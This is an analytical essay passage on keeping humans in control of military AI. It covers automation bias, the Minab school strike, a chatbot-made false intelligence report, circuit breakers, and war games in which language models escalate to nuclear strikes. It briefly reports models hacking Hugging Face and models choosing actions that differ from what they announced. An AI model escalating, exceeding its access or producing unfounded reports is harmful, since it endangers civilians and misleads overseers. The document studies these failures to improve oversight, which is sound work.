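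"Appropriate" is a flexible word. It could cover a captain who switches on a defensive system and then watches it. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants stricter rules, including timely human intervention and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. American policy is already stricter on nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, promised a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. (Governments have also made agreements about this.)

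### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes a fuller way to decide in advance, the advance control directive, modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer choose. A commander would use it to record what an autonomous system may do on a particular mission, under what conditions and with how much risk. It would also record who is responsible for each function and what data the system must keep for later review.

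The commander would first work through simulations with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. The simulations would slow down fast operations, such as a response to a cyberattack, so that people could examine each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as months of underwater surveillance, so that people stayed alert. A commander given partial or misleading information could not properly take responsibility, just as a misled patient could not properly consent. Devitt's less controversial examples include torpedoes sent to disable a particular ship and robots that search collapsed mines.

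The medical comparison also gives reason for caution, because Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that patients' directives have failed to improve the outcomes that matter. This is partly because illnesses change quickly and earlier conversations cannot cover every situation. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will keep to what was agreed. That is reassuring only while the situation matches the plan, since a machine that cannot depart from its instructions may carry them out when they no longer make sense.

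Deception makes confidence thresholds less reliable. Devitt describes a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence when it is looking at cardboard wheels. If the enemy set out nine convincing decoys for every truck, only one in ten of these reports would be right, so a rule to fire only at 95 percent confidence or higher would offer little protection.

### Circuit breakers in war

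A circuit breaker, like the five-second trading pause in the 2010 stock market crash, automatically halts activity when that activity passes a set threshold. A military version might pause an automated system after ten strikes in an hour until an officer had checked them. It could stop a runaway error before anyone knew the cause.

However, an enemy could exploit the pause. If a ship's defences halted for a minute after firing at 50 objects, an attacker could send 50 decoys and time the real missiles to arrive during that minute. An attacker could also stay below the threshold, for example by making nine small intrusions an hour, or 216 a day, when the limit is ten an hour.

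Designers can reduce both problems by varying the threshold unpredictably and by making the system fall back to a safer mode instead of switching off. After 50 shots, a ship's defences might keep firing at anything on course to hit the ship but need approval to fire at anything else. Offensive systems can usually stop completely, because a delayed attack rarely endangers the side that delays it.

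Civilian deaths could also trigger a pause. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an essay by Brian Hudson for Foreign Policy In Focus, criticizes the lack of a US rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would work slowly because someone would have to confirm what happened, but it could still stop an error that the same database would probably cause again.

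### Whether approval catches errors

Human approval is useful only if people notice when the machine is wrong, and automation bias makes this less likely. Horowitz cites an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues, in which people monitored instruments either alone or with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed problems it hadn't flagged and followed its bad advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

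Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how this varies with experience by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task. People who knew a little about AI were especially likely to trust it too much, while those who knew more were less likely to. Training should help, but the participants were members of the public at no personal risk, and trained officers under fire might behave differently.

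Reviewers also need enough time. Checking 1,000 targets for 20 seconds each takes less than six hours of work, while checking them for ten minutes each takes about 167. Working eight-hour shifts, 21 people could do the longer review in a day, and a military that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can probably find that many reviewers. If a proper check means comparing years of satellite images and takes four hours per target, the military would need 500 reviewers.

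The time is useful only if it helps reviewers find mistakes. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 targets are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of the mistakes would let 10 through, and those who catch 10 percent would let 45 through. A second review that also catches 80 percent would reduce the 10 to 2, but only if the second group uses different evidence. If everyone reads the same outdated file and nothing in it looks wrong, they could miss all 50 mistakes no matter how many times the targets are reviewed.

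*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report that Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza, made errors up to 10 percent of the time and that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp". At a 10 percent error rate, about 3,700 of its 37,000 potential targets could have been mistakes.

Planners could measure how often reviewers catch mistakes by adding known false targets to the queue, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers approved 90 out of 100 false targets, the approval step would catch only a tenth of the mistakes and still delay every decision. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

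### The Chinese cargo ship

One such error nearly caused an armed confrontation with China. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

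The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the most detailed summary of CNN's findings, the analyst asked a chatbot about data related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and produced the false finding that the cargo included nuclear weapons components. The analyst didn't notice the error, used AI again to format the findings as an official report, and sent it up the chain of command.

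Commanders prepared to intercept and board the ship. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had produced its contents, and called off the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment, and that CNN did not say what the ship was actually carrying. The claim about war is one person's judgement, and China might have answered a boarding with protests rather than force.

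People caught the error only after several of them had acted on it. Each commander who approved the preparations relied on the same report, which was formatted as usual, so they had no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources, but AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where information came from. A label showing which statements came from a chatbot, with links to the evidence, would have helped the first commander who read the report. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the services had no common guidelines for catching them in target selection.

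The boarding operation also took long enough to prepare that officials had time to take a second look and find the mistake. If the same report had gone to a system that could fire at once, they would have found it too late.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Nobody had caught the mistake in time. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182, most of them children.

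The basic facts are well supported. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) draws on satellite images and accounts from more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel. The school had once been part of a naval base, but walls had separated it from the base since about 2015. A preliminary Pentagon investigation indicated that US forces were responsible and had probably used outdated information. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit, but the government still had not directly accepted blame or released its findings.

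US forces also used AI in the campaign. According to the Washington Post, the Maven Smart System suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It ran partly on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The New York Times (2026) says Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days, and that people would always make the final decision to shoot.

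AI's role in this strike is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the site had probably been on a list already, because the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. Both accounts could be true, since Maven could have recommended a target that analysts had entered years before.

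*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, so the headline overstates what they said. By late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

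Other sources put most of the blame on people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that analysts missed public information about the school, which an internet search might have revealed, and changes in satellite images. AI could have helped with both checks. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had left a note about the site in 2019, but nobody saw it because the military's systems were not connected.

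The most serious allegation is that senior commanders approved the strikes despite database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was badly out of date. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites CNN's earlier report of these warnings and says commanders went ahead for what two sources called "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the warnings included an instruction to verify the intelligence again. If this is right, Maven may have increased the pressure to hurry, but commanders themselves decided to skip the check.

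Under the usual procedure, legal advisers already reviewed targets, and a senior commander normally had to sign off on them. A stricter limit on the software would have helped more than another signature. The software could have blocked the release of any target with an expired review until someone examined recent images. This would have had little downside for a building that had stood for years. Planners could have checked fixed targets in the weeks before the war without giving up surprise on the first day.

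A pause afterwards would have done less, because the first damage assessments took up to a week and US forces had struck 5,500 targets by 11 March. Still, Central Command could have suspended the strikes that relied on similarly old information without halting the whole campaign.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Keating reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, changed it to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. These changes could work well if the software compares the old file with new images, maps and business listings, but only rereading the file would achieve little.

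There is also reason to doubt that AI alone makes strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. Other features of the campaign may also have changed, so this does not show that AI caused the increase.

### Horowitz on overconfidence and undertrust

Horowitz argues that people's trust in a new technology often changes in three stages. At first they expect too much of it and stop looking for errors. After accidents and disappointments, they trust it too little, even though it has improved. With experience, their trust may come to match how well it works, a state he calls calibration.

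Too little trust can also be dangerous. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to newer repeating ones, which probably hurt their army's performance. A government that distrusted a good warning system might miss the system's evidence that an alarm was false. Horowitz concedes that slight distrust may be useful in missile warning because it keeps officers alert. He thinks the danger is greatest when AI is impressive enough for armed forces to deploy but still unreliable.

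His model has limits, some of which he acknowledges. Not every technology goes through a period of hype, and individuals differ. Calibration also requires experience that nuclear forces can't easily get. To be 95 percent confident that a system misjudges fewer than one alarm in 1,000, its users would need to see it judge about 3,000 in a row correctly. At ten alarms a year, that would take 300 years. Simulations could supply more alarms, but nobody knows how closely they resemble a real attack. If developers replace an AI model every few months, officers may have to start over with a new one before they have learned the old one's weaknesses.

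Horowitz's prediction that governments unsure of their ability to retaliate will take more risks with AI is still untested. He suggests that North Korea or Pakistan might find automation more tempting because a first strike could destroy more of their forces, and that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons could follow from its weaker conventional forces. In the terms of the earlier table, vulnerability makes delay more dangerous, so a vulnerable government can see an unreliable machine as necessary even if a more secure government would consider it reckless.

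Politics may matter too. Autocratic leaders who fear that their officers might disobey have a further reason to automate.

### The case for deciding through intent

Many officers would object that slow approval can lose a war. A commander who waits 15 minutes for permission will miss a launcher that moves after 10, and the enemy may not wait at all. People also make mistakes when they are tired, angry or badly trained. Two people told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude had reduced Iran's ability to strike back by speeding up the campaign.

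On this view, a commander can remain in control without approving every action. Armies have long told subordinates what to achieve and left them to decide how. Devitt illustrates the danger of dictating the method too with the battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for British forces. A commander could similarly give machines an aim and set the risks they may take, then let them react faster than headquarters could.

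But the Goose Green example also counts against advance control directives. Detailed instructions were the problem there, and Devitt expects orders for machines to be more detailed than orders for people, with many options and risks worked out beforehand. A human subordinate who sees that an order no longer serves its purpose can depart from it or ask for new instructions. More capable AI might also understand a commander's purpose from a short instruction, but the commander would have to trust its interpretation in situations neither had faced before.

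The war with Iran is weak support for the claim that speed wins. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), but almost nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces and ships. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war doesn't prove that speed is a disadvantage either, since a slower campaign might have gone no better.

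The argument for speed is strongest for missiles in flight and launchers about to fire. It is far weaker for fixed targets, which made up much of the list the United States had compiled over decades. Commanders could let machines defend a ship within strict limits while requiring a fresh, independent check of every building they plan to bomb.

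## Testing plans with war games

A war game is an exercise in which people, or software standing in for them, make decisions in an invented conflict while umpires work out the consequences. Planners use war games to find flaws in a plan before an adversary does.

### What a game can and cannot show

A single game can reveal that nobody in the room has the authority to disconnect a substation, or that two teams are counting on the same helicopters. Repeating the game exposes more problems. If one team in five would run into a particular problem, the chance of revealing it is about 49 percent with three games and about 89 percent with ten.

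Games also show how people behave when they are short of time, which is hard to learn from a written plan. CGSR's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026) adds that games can help planners test a theory of victory, meaning their account of how their actions would bring a war to an acceptable end.

A war game can't show how likely an outcome is. If three games out of ten end in nuclear war, that doesn't mean the chance of nuclear war is 30 percent. The games are not a random sample, because the designers chose a crisis already under way and the players know that nobody will die. Even if they were, with only ten games the true rate could be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

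Game designers have long disagreed about what war games are for. In the 1950s, two divisions of RAND built rival political-military games, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021). One treated international politics as a science in which numbers could predict outcomes, and the other used games to study intuition and judgement. The second use is safer for testing a plan.

### Games about a rival's AI

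RAND ran a war game involving AI and autonomous systems for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also signaled resolve and threatened the other side by changing how much freedom their machines had. RAND called the report exploratory. One game can show that such unintended escalation is possible, but not that it is common.

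CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled test. In early 2023, CSIS ran two games with 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience. The players led Green State, whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly split them into two groups whose briefings differed in one item. One group learned how Purple's AI compared with Green's, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how its government and armed forces used it.

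Purple followed a script that made it escalate in every round, whatever the players did. In the first round, players picked three responses from a menu of 24. In the second, Purple hit an airfield and a naval base, killing four Green advisers. In the third, it struck more widely, including at Green's early-warning radars.

CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in their overall approach to the crisis, how forcefully they first responded, which parts of Purple's forces they targeted, or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. The groups differed only in their response to the wider strikes, when players who didn't know about Purple's AI hit back harder with conventional weapons and argued that this would make up for what they didn't know.

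That result fits the worry that hidden capabilities make people more aggressive, but the evidence for it is weak. CSIS reports at least six comparisons, and even if the groups did not differ, six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. The findings of no difference are weak too. If the true rates of choosing a forceful response were 30 percent in one group and 60 percent in the other, a comparison with about 15 people in each group would miss the difference more often than not. CSIS accepts that it needs more observations.

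CSIS also says its findings run counter to the claim that AI makes crises escalate by accident. But people made all of Green's decisions and Purple's followed a script, so the findings don't address the fastest form of accidental escalation, in which automated systems react to each other. The RAND game did include such interactions.

Other games deal with the race to build advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which four teams typically play governments and technology companies. Its developers report that company teams stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally, and that government teams that think they are falling behind sometimes use force to stop the leader. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about the day after a country develops AGI. Players who thought AGI would give the first country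 to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's normal procedures. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought they had. The exercises couldn't establish whether AGI would provide such an advantage, but they showed officials how much their policy depends on the answer.

### Early experiments with language models

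Human players are expensive and hard to schedule, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated 14 days of interaction among eight countries. One model controlled all eight countries in each game, and each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios.

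Every model escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated later. All of them built up their armed forces even though they could have disarmed. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 occasionally did. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used them in about 7 percent of its actions.

Rivera and colleagues scored escalation in a way that can rank a model that takes many minor actions above one that uses nuclear weapons. They gave a nuclear strike 60 points, other violence 28 and military posturing 4, so 15 acts of posturing counted as much as one nuclear strike. In the scenario that began peacefully, GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as Llama 2, although GPT-4 used no violence and Llama 2 sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions, and the points for minor ones added up.

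*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a war game. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Partway through the game, an American AI weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game, each simulating whole teams of experts.

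GPT-3.5 chose 16 of 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on only 9, so the newer models were not better stand-ins for the experts. The models were more likely than the experts to order their forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but they were also more likely to turn aggressive after a cautious first move. GPT-4o did so 86 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the experts.

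The simulated teams were poor imitations of human ones. Their members hardly ever disagreed, and describing everyone on a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to what the team did. When the briefing included the president's priorities, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. The first priority was to protect American lives, and the model may have given that more weight.

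### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Later models played longer games against each other. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear-armed states through 21 crises totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

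In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached a tactical nuclear strike or an option ranked above it. Payne counts threats to destroy cities among the higher options, so actual nuclear use may have been somewhat less common. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

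Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one, because it escalated far more readily. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead in turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. A planner who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it safe.

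But the deadline games also had more alarming briefings. One told the players that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would be annihilated. Another said that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadline can't be fully separated from the rest of the scenario.

The scoring also encouraged escalation. In general, the side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. This may help explain why no model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options. Payne suggests that training might make models reluctant to give in, or that they saw any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler reason is that a side would lose territory if it backed down and its opponent didn't.

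### How much the prompt matters

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) reached a much less alarming figure in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to choose a course of action in 151 scenarios. They varied the country and the wording and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent.

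Part of the gap between this result and Payne's arises because Payne's games gave each side many chances to escalate. A 2 percent chance per decision becomes about 33 percent over 20 independent decisions. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences in the scenarios and rules. Jensen and colleagues asked isolated multiple-choice questions that nobody could win or lose.

The most useful finding for planners is that the models' answers were unstable. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, with the options in a different order each time, all five answers matched only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. Models also chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, compared with about 10 percent when advising the United States, though that may reflect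 real differences in doctrine rather than bias.

Even the language of the prompt can change the advice. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

Small changes to a model's instructions or settings can also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with one small model. Telling the model to write down ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48 percent.

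Elbaum and Panter's evidence is too limited to support their conclusion that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. They tested one model in one scenario that began peacefully, and they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that did nothing would have scored well. A short instruction can also increase escalation as well as reduce it. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a game about Greenland, a prompt that emphasised coercion raised the rate of escalation across eight models from 10.7 to 28.6 percent. With a prompt about fundamental norms of international law, the rate was 10.9 percent.

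Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same scenarios as the models, so their results can't show whether these models are more aggressive than officials would be. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. Planners who want to use a model as a player should test that model many times with the prompt they intend to use.

### AI as planning staff

Armed forces are more likely to use a model as an adviser than as a commander. In *AI Command and Staff* (Military Strategy Magazine), Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 that used Donovan, a system from Scale AI. In the first, a team planning operations in the Pacific asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this half an hour into the game, yet one of them still defended the plan: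 "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

This looks like automation bias, but it also shows anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears. The players had no plan of their own to compare with Donovan's.

In the other exercise, student strategists wrote a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first suggestion. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought was an obvious omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that models that learn from past patterns can't reason about unprecedented situations.

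The exercise doesn't support such a broad claim. The students missed Taiwan as well, and nothing in the scenario mentioned it. Donovan ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at least in the first exercise. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and neither exercise had a comparison group. Still, they sensibly advise staff to think a problem through before consulting the model, and to see it fail in training before relying on it in an operation.

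### A procedure for testing a plan

Suppose the ministry in the power-grid example wants to test its plan to cut infected substations off from outside networks. The grid will fail if 32 substations are infected, and the attack starts with one. The ministry does not know how fast the rival's software spreads, so it prepares three versions of the war game, in which the number of infected substations doubles every 30, 10 or 2 minutes.

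Before each run, an umpire picks a version at random and tells neither the players nor the staff who brief them. A computer then runs the attack in real time. It does not pause while the players talk, because stopping the clock would give them the time that the plan is supposed to do without. An observer writes down when the team notices the attack, understands it, decides what to do and finishes disconnecting the substations. The results might look like this:

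| Infections double every | Time until the grid fails | Team finishes disconnecting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 150 minutes | After 70 minutes | In time |
| 10 minutes | 50 minutes | After 67 minutes | 17 minutes late |
| 2 minutes | 10 minutes | Never | Grid fails during diagnosis |

The observer should also work out when each team lost the ability to intervene, which is earlier than the moment of failure. Disconnecting takes ten minutes, so the second team had to decide by minute 40. Suppose it noticed the attack at minute 12, understood it at minute 32, and then spent 25 minutes trying to find out who could authorise disconnecting. The deadline passed eight minutes into that search, without anyone in the room realising.

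The ministry can fix this by letting the control-room supervisor disconnect substations without asking. If that cuts the decision from 25 minutes to two, the team finishes after 44 minutes, with six to spare. This change doesn't help against the fastest version, because disconnecting the substations alone takes as long as the grid has left. For that version, the ministry needs software that disconnects substations automatically, or a grid with fewer outside connections.

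The ministry should then test the revised plan with new players, because the old ones know what is coming. In some runs, a harmless fault should cause the alarm. Otherwise players will learn to disconnect everything at the first sign of trouble, and a plan that overreacts will look good. In at least a few runs, people who know the plan should play the rival and try to defeat it. A script like the one CSIS used makes groups easier to compare, but leaves no one looking for the plan's weaknesses.

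Language models can play thousands of war games at low cost to search for ways a plan could fail, and the ministry can then check those failures in games with human players. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every run, shuffling the options and varying the countries, so that planners don't mistake a result caused by the prompt's wording for a finding.

### How a game can mislead

A game can make a plan look safe because both sides think alike. Payne ran one scenario, a test of a country's alliances, with several pairs of models. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played Gemini, the crisis escalated to threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. A planner who had used GPT-5.2 for both sides would have concluded that the scenario was stable.

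Using the same model for both sides can also hide its mistakes. GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint from its opponents than they showed. If it played a copy of itself, that prediction would often be right, and running the game a thousand times wouldn't reveal the problem. Similarly, if the model never considers a certain kind of attack, neither side will try it. Using models from different developers helps, but models trained on much of the same text may share some blind spots, as may human players from the same staff college.

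Designers can cause similar trouble when they share the planners' assumptions. If the ministry's own staff wrote the grid game, they might assume that the telephones would keep working during an attack, because the plan assumes it. Every team would then reach the supervisor by telephone, and the plan would pass. Designers can also build in the opposite conclusion. If a game's briefing says that the first side to strike will survive, nobody learns anything new when players strike first.

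A war game can't test an assumption that is built into its rules, so planners can compare the plan's critical assumptions with the rules to find any that appear in both. The ministry could cut off the telephones in the next run and have the scenario written by someone who expects the plan to fail.

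## Agreements and communication between adversaries

A ministry can rewrite its plan to fix some of the flaws a war game exposes, but others depend on what the adversary does. Agreements with the adversary can slow events down, help each side tell an accident from an attack, and reveal some hidden capabilities.

### The hotline

On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a long letter proposing a way out. American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode it. Before they answered, Khrushchev sent a second letter with tougher terms, and Moscow radio broadcast it because that was faster than a diplomatic telegram. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled that the embassy handed its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle.

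The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. They chose teleprinters over telephones because written messages gave translators time to work and were less likely to be misunderstood. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and a US aircraft carrier sent planes towards it. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the planes were only going to investigate. Soviet officers might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

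A message also has to reach the people who monitor for attacks. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket off Norway that looked like a submarine-launched missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Scientists had launched the rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice on to the radar crews.

### What the United States and China have agreed

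American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings, a Washington research institute, calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. The dialogue lapsed when the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

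In May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the Chinese and U.S. presidents had agreed to resume official dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments had held no such dialogue for two years, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds remarkable given the growing number of incidents involving advanced AI.

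The clearest written commitment came in September 2026, in a White House fact sheet on Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The United States and China set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The two countries also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, but the White House did not define an incident. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

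Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed the two countries held an AI dialogue after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. On the day of the summit, Trump wrote of AI that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and said China agreed. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, said that people should always keep the development of AI under control.

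The November talks in Shenzhen produced a broader promise, but the evidence for it is weaker. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that neither government put that agreement in a written statement after the talks. China's account, quoted in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), contains only the general phrase that AI should stay "always under human control".

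Even Bessent's version can be read in two ways. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". A ship's automatic missile defences would break the first rule but might not break the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. A planner can therefore assume that a channel exists on paper, but cannot yet rely on any Chinese limit on automated weapons.

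### Whether a call can help in time

If each side needs five minutes to write, translate and approve a message, a question and its answer take ten. In Blair's timetable for a Russian missile attack, a question sent at minute 4 would bring an answer at minute 14, three minutes before the president's last chance to decide. Two automated systems that exchange a response every half second would exchange 1,200 in those ten minutes, so no channel between people could stop the exchange while it was happening.

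Governments can use a communication channel before a crisis to agree that their systems will halt after a set number of exchanges until an officer restarts them. After an incident, they can use it to explain, for example, that a cyberattack was not meant to damage missile-warning systems. A call could also help with mistakes that unfold more slowly, such as the American plan to board a Chinese cargo ship.

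A call explaining an intrusion as an accident is less informative if an attacker would make the same call. Roytburg mentions that OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to work out whether the US government had ordered it. Suppose that out of 100 such intrusions, 40 were attacks and 60 were accidents, and that American officials called to explain 54 of the accidents but also called and lied about 24 of the attacks. Of the 78 intrusions followed by a call, 24 would be attacks, so a call would lower the chance that an intrusion was an attack only from 40 to 31 percent.

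Now suppose a call counts only if it includes the means to shut down the intruding software. Officials might provide this in 42 of the accidents, but an attacker would rarely give up the means to stop its own attack, so perhaps only 4 of the attacks would involve such a call. After a call like this, the chance that the intrusion was an attack would be about 9 percent. Governments would therefore benefit more from a channel if they agreed in advance what technical details a report must contain.

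A channel can also do harm if nobody answers it. In the original example, officials stay silent about 16 attacks and 6 accidents, so silence would raise the chance of an attack to 73 percent. This is a practical worry with China, whose defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Rules of conduct

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for people to keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the 2026 dialogue began, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China.

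A commitment to keep people in the launch decision is narrow. A government could let AI judge whether missiles are coming, rank the possible responses and draft the order, and still keep the commitment if a president approved the launch. Horowitz accepts that limit but thinks the commitment is worth having because it would rule out systems that fire automatically when they detect an attack. However, the countries most tempted by such systems, those least sure they could retaliate after a first strike, are also the least likely to sign.

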